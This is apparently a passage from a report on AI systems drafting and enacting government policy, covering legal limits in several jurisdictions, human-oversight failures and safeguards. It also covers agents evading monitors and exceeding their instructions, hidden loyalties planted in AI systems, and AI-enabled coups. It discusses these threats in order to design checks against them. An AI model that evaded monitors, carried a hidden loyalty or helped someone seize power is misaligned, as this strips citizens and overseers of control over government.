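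Older cases suggest that a human role may be required but hard to enforce. In 1936 the Supreme Court considered a complaint that the secretary of agriculture had fixed livestock traders' fees without hearing the evidence or the arguments. It held that "the one who decides must hear", although assistants could sift and summarise the evidence for him. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the secretary about how he had reached his decision. Courts also generally presume that officials have done their duty unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. This presumption of regularity, which appears in the title of Dooling's paper on AI and rulemaking, would apply equally to an official who signed a Gemini draft without reading it and one who had spent a month on it.

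Challengers therefore need to find out how the agency wrote the rule. Skerry suggests that a court could require an agency to explain how its AI product was designed, what prompts staff gave it, and how they checked the answers. That would be useful, but a court is unlikely to ask if it doesn't know the agency used AI. A 2022 law requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but an entry such as "drafting assistance" wouldn't tell a trucking company whether AI had written the rule that raised its costs. Skerry also describes a bill, H.R. 67, that would add AI to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments, though it would not settle who must decide on the rule.

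No court appears to have ruled on a general regulation that a federal agency drafted with AI. The closest decision is the May 2026 ruling against the government over the humanities grants that DOGE employees cancelled using ChatGPT's answers. Cancelling a grant affects a particular recipient and doesn't involve the Administrative Procedure Act's public comment procedure, so the ruling doesn't settle what an agency must do before it adopts an AI-drafted regulation.

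### France and Germany

European countries have rules specifically for automated administration, but most of these rules concern decisions about individuals. In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that allowed officials to base such decisions entirely on an algorithm. The senators who challenged the law argued that self-learning software could change the rules it applied, and that the government would therefore be giving up part of its power to make regulations.

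The Council upheld the law with conditions. A person must be able to appeal, and the authority can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The authority must also understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. For this reason, the Council ruled that an authority can't base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

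In its answer to the senators, the Council also found that the government had not given up its regulatory power (its power to make general rules), because the algorithm would apply criteria that officials had defined in advance. The government could not use that defence for a program that learned its own criteria. A French city could probably let software check every van against a published pollution threshold. Its legal position would be much weaker if the software chose a new threshold each night, although the Council has not decided such a case.

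Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act has allowed fully automatic administrative acts only if another law permits them and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. A fee that depends only on a car's engine size could meet the second condition, but a decision about which streets to close could not, because it requires someone to weigh one group's inconvenience against another's health.

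An administrative act usually settles one case, but German law also treats some general orders, such as traffic signs, as administrative acts. Section 35a can therefore cover measures that bind every driver on a road. An electronic sign that changes the speed limit automatically seems to break the ban on discretion. One could argue that officials used their discretion beforehand, when they decided which limit the sign would show at each level of traffic. That argument is reasonable if the table of speeds is fixed, but not if the software works out the table itself.

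Section 35a doesn't cover regulations, the general rules that ministers issue under a statute. Article 80 of Germany's constitution lets parliament give the power to issue regulations to the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments. The list doesn't include software. The statute must define the content, purpose and extent of the power, and the recipient can pass the power on if the statute allows it. Article 80 doesn't stop a minister from adopting a language model's draft, as long as the regulation stays within the statute.

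### The European Union

The EU's treaties set similar limits on its own rule-making. Legislators can empower the European Commission to adopt general rules on details, but must make the essential choices themselves. In *Meroni* (1958), the European Court of Justice held that a European institution could give an outside body clearly defined executive powers, subject to supervision, but not wide discretion over policy. No EU court appears to have applied this reasoning to software. If a court did, a level 4 system with narrow limits would be more likely to be upheld than a level 5 system.

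The best-known European provision on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and national or EU laws that include safeguards. Article 22 protects individuals whose data is processed, so it has little to do with general rules. The plumber could rely on it if a camera read his number plate and software fined him with no human involvement, but he couldn't use it to challenge the threshold of 43.

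More personalised rules would blur this distinction. If one of Casey and Niblett's self-driving laws gave a tired driver her own speed limit, it would look much more like a decision about her than a general rule, and Article 22 might apply. As governments fit rules more precisely to individuals, more of their policy could come under data protection law.

A 2023 European Court of Justice ruling on Article 22 also offers some guidance on nominal human approval. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding whether to lend. The agency argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A court that took the same approach to rule-making would ask how much an official had relied on the AI draft, not only whether she had signed it.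 But the ruling interpreted one privacy provision, and it doesn't bind courts that review regulations.

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws.

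Drafting or enacting general rules is not on the list. The public-sector uses listed include assessing whether a person qualifies for benefits, examining asylum applications, and helping judges research and interpret the law. A system that decides whether one mother can receive housing benefit is therefore high-risk, while one that sets the income limit for every family in the country may not be, even though it affects far more people. The list also includes safety components in the management of road traffic, which might cover software that sets speed limits to prevent crashes. The diesel restriction is harder to fit into this category because its purpose is cleaner air.

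The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the areas the list already covers. One of these is "administration of justice and democratic processes", and the Commission could argue that making regulations belongs there. Adding that use would not ban level 4 systems, because Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene but does not generally require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect.

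### The legal position in late 2026

| Jurisdiction | Barred | Allowed | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Software taking over a public power that belongs to an official | AI as an official's tool, with a clear legal basis and human oversight | Whether the government may call a program a minister; whether an official may adopt its choices without checking them |
| United States | Federal rules without the notice, comments and reasons that the law requires; probably also software issuing rules alone | AI help with drafting and sorting comments, if the agency meets its ordinary duties | How closely an official must examine an AI draft; whether software may revise a formula after the public has commented on it |
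| France | Individual decisions based solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval | Automated individual decisions under criteria fixed in advance, with a right to an explanation and an appeal | General rules whose settings a self-learning system chooses |
| Germany | Fully automatic administrative acts that involve discretion or judgment; parliament giving software the power to issue regulations | Automatic acts that another law permits and that leave no discretion; ministers adopting AI drafts within their powers | Whether officials can exercise discretion in advance by programming a learning system |
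| European Union | Solely automated decisions with significant effects on a person, unless an exception applies; giving outside bodies wide discretion over EU policy | AI drafting of general rules, which is not on the AI Act's high-risk list | Whether *Meroni* applies to software; whether some policy systems count as high-risk traffic safety components |

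## What human oversight would such a system need?

Laws on automated government usually rely on a person who can reject or reverse the software's decisions. The evidence suggests that this person would miss many mistakes, and a system that changed policy hundreds of times a day would overwhelm any reviewer. Such a system would also need safeguards that work when nobody reads each change, such as limits set by elected officials, a trial before launch, an outside body that can stop the system, and money to repair any damage.

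### Does a human approver catch mistakes?

Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by software, a rule an agency can satisfy by having someone sign them. Others let officials override the software. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight, which means the official must also understand the software and weigh other information.

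Green found little evidence that any of these oversight requirements works. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but typically to detain people the software had recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the software's advice sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the advice. Green adds that an oversight requirement can do harm by reassuring lawmakers about a bad algorithm and letting the agency blame a junior employee.

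Some evidence is more encouraging. Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc also found no automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence, and were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of the prediction's source. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants. The researchers suggested that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

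These experiments suggest that replacing the software with a human adviser wouldn't stop a reviewer from accepting whatever advice fits her prejudices. They compared two sources of advice, so they don't show that officials are good at catching mistakes.

Language models' output is harder to review because its mistakes come in fluent prose. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants checked AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks. They were generally less accurate on the three tasks with errors planted by the researchers than on the two without errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that was right most of the time, and finds that giving them useful help is hard.

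According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations reduce blind acceptance of advice only if they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. In one experiment it describes, explanations raised people's trust in both right and wrong answers, while sources helped them tell the two apart. An order setting the diesel threshold at 43 should therefore link each figure to the record it came from, so that the commissioner can check it in seconds. This would probably help her more than a paragraph about why 43 is reasonable.

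Nearly all of this research concerns decisions about individuals or short writing tasks. Someone reviewing a general rule might do better, because she can spend longer on it, or worse, because she may never find out whether she was right.

### Reviewing 400 changes a day

Suppose the city in the diesel example also lets its software adjust parking charges, delivery hours and speed limits, and the software proposes 400 changes a day. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, the work takes

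*400 × 20 = 8,000 minutes, or about 133 hours*

Reviewing 400 changes a day would occupy 19 reviewers for seven hours each. If 2% of the changes are harmful, the software proposes eight harmful changes a day. If reviewers catch 70% of those, an average of 2.4 still take effect each day, or almost 900 a year.

The reviewers will also stop some good changes. If they reject 5% of the 392 harmless ones, they will block about 20, along with the five or six harmful ones. Their manager will see that about four in five of their objections were mistaken, and may tell them to object less often.

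The city can measure the catch rate by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into the scans that security staff check. It needs to plant many errors to get a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

As the software improves, harmful changes become rarer and the reviewers' job gets duller. Each reviewer reads 21 changes a day, so she sees a harmful one every two or three days if the rate is 2%, but only about every 48 working days if it is 0.1%. Few people can stay alert for something they see five times a year. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research that explains over-reliance on automation by how people divide their attention.

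A city that can't afford 19 reviewers could have another program select the riskiest changes. Suppose it selects 40, including six of the eight harmful ones. Two reviewers can read them all, and if the lighter load raises their catch rate to 90%, they stop 5.4 harmful changes on average, almost as many as the 19 reviewers did. But if the 40 include only two harmful changes, the other six will go through even if the reviewers catch both. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues more generally that oversight of AI in public services depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Its experiment covered one task and one model and did not test reviewers, so it doesn't show how good the city's selection would be.

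### Watching an agent while it works

A reviewer who reads a finished order can judge its wording and reasons, but can't tell from the text whether an agent also edited the permit database while putting the order into force.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents need a different kind of oversight. It sorts government systems into five types: hand-coded rules, models with learned logic that experts can inspect, models with learned logic that they can't, general-purpose models such as language models, and agents. For the first four types, an official can check whether a particular output is correct. An agent takes a series of actions, so officials also need to know whether its guardrails are adequate and be able to monitor and interrupt it as it runs.

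The usual terms for human oversight predate autonomous policymaking systems. A person is "in the loop" if she approves each decision, "on the loop" if she monitors the system and handles exceptions, and "over the loop" if she sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. The first corresponds to level 2 on the delegation scale, and the other two cover much of levels 3 to 5. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people devised these models for software that classifies something and hands the result to a person.

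Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that reviewing an agent's work afterwards is a weak safeguard because an agent may act differently in the same circumstances. Investigators therefore can't reliably reproduce what happened, and one breach reveals little about what the agent will do next. Reed and colleagues want supervisors to have logs and test results in real time, clear routes for reporting a problem upward, and possibly the authority to suspend the system. They studied private companies under outside regulators, whereas a government that used an agent to make policy would be supervising itself.

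People can't do this monitoring alone. If each of the city's 400 daily changes takes 50 steps, the agent performs 20,000 actions a day, and one person watching for seven hours would have 1.3 seconds to check each one. Reed and colleagues accept that only automated supervision could keep up. They cite a 2026 review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that recommended using AI agents to supervise financial firms.

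But a language model may be a poor supervisor. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models as reviewers of scientific manuscripts and found them potentially useful for generating comments under human oversight, but unsuitable for scoring, screening or checking figures. The test covered one research field, and newer models may do better. Reed and colleagues also warn that training can reward agents for evading their monitors. The city should therefore combine any AI supervisor with simple fixed checks, such as a program that blocks every attempt to write to the permit database. These checks will miss unfamiliar problems, but the wording of a document cannot change how they work.

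### Aims and limits from an elected body

An elected council should choose the system's aim, the weights in its cost formula and the range for each setting. This stops an analyst from deciding alone how many hours of residents' time a hospital admission is worth. The limits should be built into software that the agent can't change. Reed and colleagues argue that an organisation can't rely on a policy of reviewing its agent's decisions, and must use technical means to restrict what the agent can do.

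Limits can fail even if the software stays within all of them. On the same day, the diesel software could choose the lowest threshold, the largest zone and the longest list of vehicles that the council allows, and shut out most of the city's vans. Aave's limit failed in a similar way, because it limited one number but not a related one. A cap on the total effect, such as 2,000 vehicles turned away in a week, would help. But if the cap is too tight, the software can't act on the worst days, when the restriction would do the most good.

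### Trials, and Amsterdam's Smart Check

A government can try a new policy in a few districts and compare them with similar districts that keep the old one. Suppose monthly hospital admissions fall from 100 to 92 in the trial districts and from 100 to 95 in the others. The policy probably prevented three admissions, not eight, because admissions fell by five without it. This comparison protects against adopting policies that worked only in the software's simulations or were based on coincidences in its data.

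Trials can mislead too. If vans avoid the trial districts by driving through the comparison districts, admissions may rise there and make the policy look better than it is. Trials can also easily miss rare harms. If a policy seriously injures one person in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people has an 82% chance of including no victims.

Before a project starts, officials should decide which results would make them stop it, because they will find it harder to be strict after spending the money. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. After an early version wrongly flagged too many people from migrant backgrounds, the city adjusted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the model showed a different bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at choosing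 which applications to investigate. Because the model had failed the tests agreed in advance, Amsterdam ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000.

Stopping Smart Check was easier than stopping a system that makes policy would be, because caseworkers were still doing the job and Smart Check only selected applications for them to examine. The tests also couldn't settle whether Amsterdam should screen welfare applicants this way at all, which an advisory council that included benefit recipients had opposed. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a study of how AI can support authoritarian practices, includes Smart Check among six systems, alongside a Chinese surveillance platform. It compares how governments developed and used the systems, and does not claim that they did similar harm. One of its general findings is that safeguards fail when the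 people using a system don't follow them. Amsterdam's safeguards did not fail in that way, at least when the city had to decide whether to stop.

A trial also needs a standard for judging the system. Reed and colleagues suggest that autonomous AI should perform at least as well as a person in the same situation. Amsterdam could apply that standard because it knew how its caseworkers performed. A city testing a system that sets policy would first have to let officials set the policy in some of the trial districts, so that it could compare their results with the software's.

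### Delay, public reasons and logs

A delay between announcing a change and putting it into effect gives people time to find mistakes and prepare. A plumber could move a job to another day, and a hospital could point out that the change would block its laundry vans. This works only if the people affected hear about the change in time and an official has to answer them.

In a closed-loop policy, waiting a period before applying each new toll would cause the same growing swings in traffic as late data, unless the city made its software react less strongly and so correct real problems more slowly. If the city delayed only new restrictions and let relaxations take effect immediately, it would favour drivers over children with asthma, who can be harmed when a restriction is lifted.

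Published reasons let outsiders test the city's claims, and logs help investigators find everyone affected by a fault. For each change, the log should include the old and new settings, the data the software used, the model version, the legal authority for the change, and every file the agent altered. A model's own account of its reasoning may be incomplete, so it can't replace this record. The city also needs a way to search the log by street and date, since nobody will read 146,000 entries a year.

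Agencies have a reason to keep poor logs. Reed and colleagues observe that an organisation can plausibly claim ignorance if it monitors its AI lightly, but produces evidence against itself if it monitors closely. A legislature could respond by making a missing log an offence in itself.

Good logs and consistent review can create a different weakness. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, analyses it with a formal model of an agency that uses fixed criteria to decide which actions pass review. The criteria make it easier to spot violations, but officials in a later government can also study them and learn what will get through. Suppose a legally doubtful order has a 10% chance of passing an automated review, and each rewording gives it a fresh chance. The probability that at least one of 30 versions passes is

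*1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%*

If the city logs only approved orders, the log will omit the 29 failed attempts that may have come before one. The city should log failures too, limit resubmissions, and send repeated attempts to a person. Peterson doesn't want governments to abandon logs or standard procedures. His model shows how this abuse could happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

### Stopping the system and running the policy by hand

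Somebody outside the programme should be able to suspend it, because the people who run it may have strong reasons to continue. The Emirati prime minister, for example, will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt AI agents. An auditor with her own budget, direct access to the logs and the legal power to order a halt would have less reason to keep it running. Reed and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to suspend them if they have reason to think there may be a risk. That duty might not cover software that makes general policy, and it leaves the initial decision to suspend to the organisation using the system.

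An auditor may still hesitate to stop the diesel software if she doesn't know which rule will apply the next morning. Freezing the current settings could preserve the error that worried her, while restoring last month's could surprise thousands of drivers. The council should choose a fallback in advance, such as a fixed threshold of 50 and the smallest zone.

The city also has to keep staff who can run the fallback. Green cites research from 1983 showing that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause people to lose their skills. Traffic planners who haven't set a restriction for three years will be slow and nervous when the software stops. They could practise by running the policy by hand one day a month, using simpler rules because they can't produce 400 changes a day. These practice days cost money and may produce slightly worse policy, so they will be easy to cut from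 the budget. But if nobody can take over from the software, the auditor will be very reluctant to stop it.

### Undoing changes and paying for the damage

Rollback undoes mistakes that got past the other safeguards. It is simple for one setting but difficult when later changes depend on earlier ones. Suppose the software lowered the diesel threshold on Monday and exempted more vans on Tuesday to soften the effect. If the city reverses only Monday's change, it will be left with exemptions that no longer make sense, so it needs a record of which changes depend on which.

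Restoring the setting doesn't repay anyone. If a faulty order turned away 3,000 vans and each driver lost $150, the city would owe $450,000, and paying it wouldn't undo the harm to a plumber who had already sold his van. The city could pay quickly if its cameras had recorded the number plates, but those records would also show where people had been driving. Deleting the records after 90 days would protect drivers' privacy, but the city then couldn't identify the victims of a fault it found in the fourth month.

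The department that runs the software should pay compensation for its mistakes from the department's own budget. Otherwise the department might benefit from those mistakes, as when the Australian government counted false Robodebt claims as savings.

### Expiry dates and appeals

An expiry date makes a policy lapse unless somebody renews it. This guards against policies that outlive their purpose, such as the twenty-year-old one that a Honolulu official mistook for law. Expiry dates work badly if they apply to every small change. If the software makes 400 changes a day and half are still in use when they expire, officials have 200 renewals to consider each day and will probably approve them in bulk. The software could also reissue an expiring order as a new one. A better approach is to put the expiry date on the power the council grants the software, so that the whole system stops after a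 year unless the council votes to continue it.

Even a sensible policy can treat someone badly in a situation nobody foresaw. A carer who has to drive an old van into a zone that restricts older vehicles to reach a patient should be able to appeal to a person who can grant an exemption. Green warns that appeals rely on the person already harmed to seek help, and that many people don't know how to appeal or can't afford to. The official who hears the appeal may also defer to the software.

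Individual appeals can also hide a fault in the rule. If 30 carers win exemptions, the city has treated those 30 fairly, but others who never appealed are still excluded. The council could require officials to reconsider the rule after, say, ten successful appeals on the same ground.

### Two designs for controlling AI in government

The UAE white paper's framework, "Governance-in-the-Loop", is meant to keep AI within its authority by having an authorised person in command at every critical point from data to decision. In comments to Pinsent Masons, the lawyer Marie Chowdhry inferred from the white paper that the government has in mind role-based authority, kill switches, audit trails, and reviews of ethics and risk.

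Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose what they call the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It starts from a gap in existing technology, which can establish that an agent had a password for the permit database but not that it had the legal authority to change a permit. Under their proposal:

1. A registry lists each AI system and links it to an identifiable legal person, such as a company or a public body, who answers for it.
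2. A machine-readable legal document sets out what the agent may do and is cryptographically attached to its entry in the registry.
3. When the agent tries to act, software checks the action against that document and the law in force at the time.
4. The agent's authority can be revoked, which works as a legal kill switch.

In the diesel case, this architecture could block the agent's edit to the permit database because the council had authorised the agent only to issue orders. Governance-in-the-Loop would catch the edit only if the government had classed such edits as critical and the person responsible noticed it. The Emirati approach is better for judging whether a lawful act is sensible. The architecture could confirm that the agent had the power to set a threshold of 43, but a person would still have to judge whether 43 was too low. A government could use both, with software checking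 authority at every step and people judging the most important choices.

Both designs are largely untested. The Emirati system is still in development, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. Their architecture also depends on translating the law into a form software can check, which is easy for a numerical range such as 40 to 60 but hard for a duty to act reasonably.

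The two papers on agents also disagree about responsibility. Reed and colleagues worry that agents behave too unpredictably for regulators to keep assigning responsibility as if people can foresee and control the risks. Blycha and colleagues reply to that kind of argument that legal responsibility generally depends on whether someone could foresee the type of harm, not exactly how it would happen. They conclude that a responsible official couldn't authorise an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it, because published incidents have already shown that agents can exceed their instructions. Their answer is more convincing for a government, which can choose not to use an agent.

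### Which safeguards suit each level

| Safeguard | Level 3: takes effect unless someone objects | Level 4: changes settings within limits | Level 5: writes and enacts new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims and limits from an elected body | Types of order that may take effect this way, and a maximum number per day | A range for each setting and a cap on the total effect | Subjects, rights and penalties that the system may not touch |
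| Trial with a comparison group | Before launch | Before launch and after each major change to the model | For every new rule |
| Delay | Long enough to read every order | None for a toll; a day or more for most settings | Weeks or months |
| Public reasons and logs | Complete before the reviewer's time starts | Searchable, with regular checks of a sample | Full reasons for each rule and a record of the agent's actions |
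| Independent power to suspend | An outside body, as well as the reviewer | An outside body, with automatic stops | An outside body and the legislature |
| Rollback and compensation | The previous order returns | The previous setting returns, with money set aside for victims | The previous rule returns, after a check of later rules that depend on it |
| Expiry | Each order | The grant of power | Each rule and the grant of power |
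| Appeal to a person | Against the effect on one person | The same, with repeated successes leading to a review of the setting | Against the effect and the rule itself |
| Retained staff | Enough to read every order | Enough to run a simpler version | Enough to write and run a replacement |

At level 3, the reviewer's time matters most. The duty officer in the diesel example had six hours for forty notices. At 20 minutes each, she could read 18. The council could cap the orders at 18 a night. Alternatively, it could make every order lapse unless she confirmed it, which would move the system back to level 2.

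At level 4, most of the protection comes from the limits and the trial. At level 5, the council can't set a range for a rule nobody has thought of yet, so each new rule needs much the same scrutiny as one written by people.

### Does this much oversight remove the gain in speed?

For new rules, the trial and notice period would remove most of the speed advantage of automation. Suppose people need 30 days to draft a regulation, and the trial and notice period take another 150. Software that writes the draft in 20 minutes shortens the process from 180 days to about 150, or by one sixth. Supporters of level 5 could save much more time by dropping the trial, but they would then discover the rule's faults by applying it to everyone.

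The objection is much weaker at level 4, where most of the work comes before launch. A council might spend six months setting limits and running a trial, after which the software could adjust a toll every six minutes without waiting for approval. The city would still check a random sample. If officials spent an hour on each of 20 changes a day, out of 400, three people could do the work instead of 19. They would see too few changes to stop most isolated errors. But if a fault affected one change in ten, and officials recognised it in 70% of the affected changes they checked, they would have about a 77% chance of finding it on the first day.

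Emergencies are the strongest case for letting software act before anyone reviews the decision, as stock exchanges do with automatic trading halts. A city could let its software close a road immediately when sensors detect a gas leak, with the closure ending after two hours unless an official extends it. This argument doesn't justify letting the software raise parking charges overnight, because nobody is in danger if that change waits for the council to review it.

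## What would it do to political power and public consent?

People might still have good reasons to oppose a policymaking system that passed its trials, stayed within its limits and made better policy than the officials it replaced. They may not want to live under rules that they can't understand or influence. They may also worry about who controls an administration that never refuses an order.

### Danaher's argument about algocracy

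The philosopher John Danaher makes the best-known argument about understanding and influence in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He defines an algocracy as a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit what people in the system can do. A tax office whose software picks the firms to audit is partly an algocracy, even if an official signs every letter.

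Danaher models his argument on the political philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good results make a decision legitimate, and some people are better at achieving them, those people should apparently be in charge. Estlund rejects this conclusion because he thinks a government owes people reasons they can understand and accept. Danaher expects people to hand power to software for its superior knowledge, just as they might hand it to experts, and he thinks Estlund's objection then applies again. His argument runs as follows:

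1. Legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can take part in and understand.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Someone who judges governments only by results will reject the first premise. Danaher replies that such a person might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it led to more accurate verdicts. Danaher himself thinks procedures and results both matter, so his conclusion is more modest than it looks. The diesel software could take decisions away from residents and still be worth having if it kept enough of them out of hospital.

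Danaher also argues that treating citizens as moral equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, though they don't need to follow every line of code. In the diesel case, the plumber would need to know what the city's cost formula counts and how much weight it gives each factor. A supporter of the software might think it enough to know that the city turns vans away to protect people's lungs, but Danaher disagrees.

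The second premise is a factual claim, and Danaher gives three reasons for it. Companies and agencies keep algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even its programmers may struggle to explain, and each new program interacts with many others. He compares the result to an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know this saves room, but they can't find anything without the software. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, similarly argues that officials often review only the end of a process that other people's objectives and constraints have already shaped.

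The public can check and challenge some algorithms but not others. Anyone can use published figures and simple arithmetic to check the yearly increase in American Social Security benefits, and voters can ask Congress to change the formula. Both are much harder with a program that learns a new threshold every night.

Danaher considered giving each citizen a personal AI assistant that could explain the government's systems to her. He doubted this would help, because a company would have to build the assistant and she would have to trust it. He also noted that strong players in human-computer chess teams could do worse because they overruled the computer too often. Today's language models make such an assistant far easier to provide than it was in 2016, but a citizen who can't check its explanation is still relying on a system she doesn't understand.

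### Experts whom people already can't follow

One could reply that people already obey experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Few borrowers could explain why a central bank raised interest rates, yet most pay the higher rate without thinking the bank illegitimate. *Beyond Technocracy & Populism in the U.S. Administrative State* describes supporters of expert administration who go further. They blame doubts about its legitimacy on misunderstanding or outside interference, and they want more and better administration.

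Danaher answers that governments already defer to experts in this way, but that the practice may not deserve protection. It may be a compromise between good results and public understanding, and software could make that compromise worse by widening the gap between experts and everyone else. This answer is rather thin, because if an independent central bank is legitimate, legitimacy can't require full public understanding.

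*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) distinguishes understanding a decision, by seeing the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind it, from knowing which official or institution is responsible for it. A central bank's responsibility is clear even to people who find its economics baffling. Its leaders explain their votes at public hearings, and outside economists can tell everyone else when the explanation is poor. A city could make its transport commissioner answer for the diesel software in the same way, but she would find it hard to defend 400 changes a day that she hadn't read.

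Public acceptance of independent experts is also less settled than the reply assumes. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of some expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The majority argued that people should know whom to blame, and whom to fire, when officials use power badly. It exempted the Federal Reserve because of the country's tradition of central banking, but an American agency that ran on AI would have no such tradition to cite.

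### Officials who can refuse

Leaders depend on civil servants to carry out their orders, so civil servants can limit what a leader does by refusing. In 1972 President Nixon's White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in a safe and later gave it to congressional investigators.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains why soldiers and civil servants act as a check on abuses of power. They have their own values, a duty to obey the law, and less legal protection than the president, so they have reasons to resist. A government could build AI systems that obey every instruction and don't fear prison or worry about their reputations after leaving government. A few of these systems might eventually do the work of a whole department.

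The number of people involved matters as well. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, each with a 5% chance of refusing, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one refuses is

*1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%*

If 100 officials must carry out an order and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 99%. If 100 copies of the same AI system do the work and all respond alike, the chance is only 5%. Real officials influence and frighten one another, so the true figure for people would be lower than 99%. One refusal may not stop the order, but it may alert a journalist or a judge.

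*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* compares the size and continuity of the civil service to ballast. New presidents often find that their orders have little effect until thousands of people change how they work. If AI did that work, a president could change the government's behaviour at once, and each election would matter more. This may appeal to the president's voters if they have watched officials delay his programme. The independence that lets officials protect democracy by refusing unlawful orders also lets them frustrate voters by quietly obstructing lawful ones.

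Officials also refuse less often than the argument suggests. Nearly all of those who ran Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit system did as they were told, some of them for years. In the United States, refusal is also becoming a weaker check on power. Caputo reports that new rules allow the government to dismiss some career officials at will, while agencies have listed more than 3,600 uses of AI.

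*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that even when a government's leaders behave well, AI may help with one of a bureaucracy's two tasks while interfering with the other. These tasks are carrying out the legislature's laws and looking after the long-term stability of the state and the public, and both depend on officials who can make moral judgements. For example, an obedient system might apply a new pension law perfectly without anyone warning that the fund will run out in ten years. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* links the American cost-cutting effort to a view of bureaucracy as centralised coordination. On that view, a government loses very little by replacing officials with obedient software.

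Developers could instead design government AI to refuse illegal orders, and the Institute for Law & AI supports this. But the law has gaps, and a capable system could find a lawful way to do most of what a leader wanted. The leader might also have the system retrained, which few people outside the department using it would notice. Replacing thousands of officials who refused would take longer and attract more attention.

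### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed others to fight and administer for them, and AI could remove this dependence. The report identifies three main dangers:

- A head of state or a company's chief executive could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to one person.
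- Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and activate them later.
- A small group could get exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, and most versions of the scenario require AI that can replace large numbers of soldiers and officials. Courts, foreign governments and rival companies could also obstruct an attempt. The probability is therefore very uncertain. Such a coup wouldn't require the AI to disobey anyone, and the danger is greater when the AI does exactly what its controller wants.

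A leader could abuse a policymaking system without using force. If AI agents set the criteria for tax audits, building permits and business inspections, the leader could punish the opposition's donors by changing the criteria slightly, and each letter they received would look routine. A shared platform makes this easier. The single access point to the Emirates' FedAI, for example, might allow someone to redirect every agent at once.

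The report recommends rules against AI that serves one person's bid for power, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most powerful systems. A government that uses AI to make policy could also give each department a separate system and require more than one institution to approve changes to any of them. This would cost more and make coordination somewhat harder, as dividing power among people does.

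### Asking the legislature first

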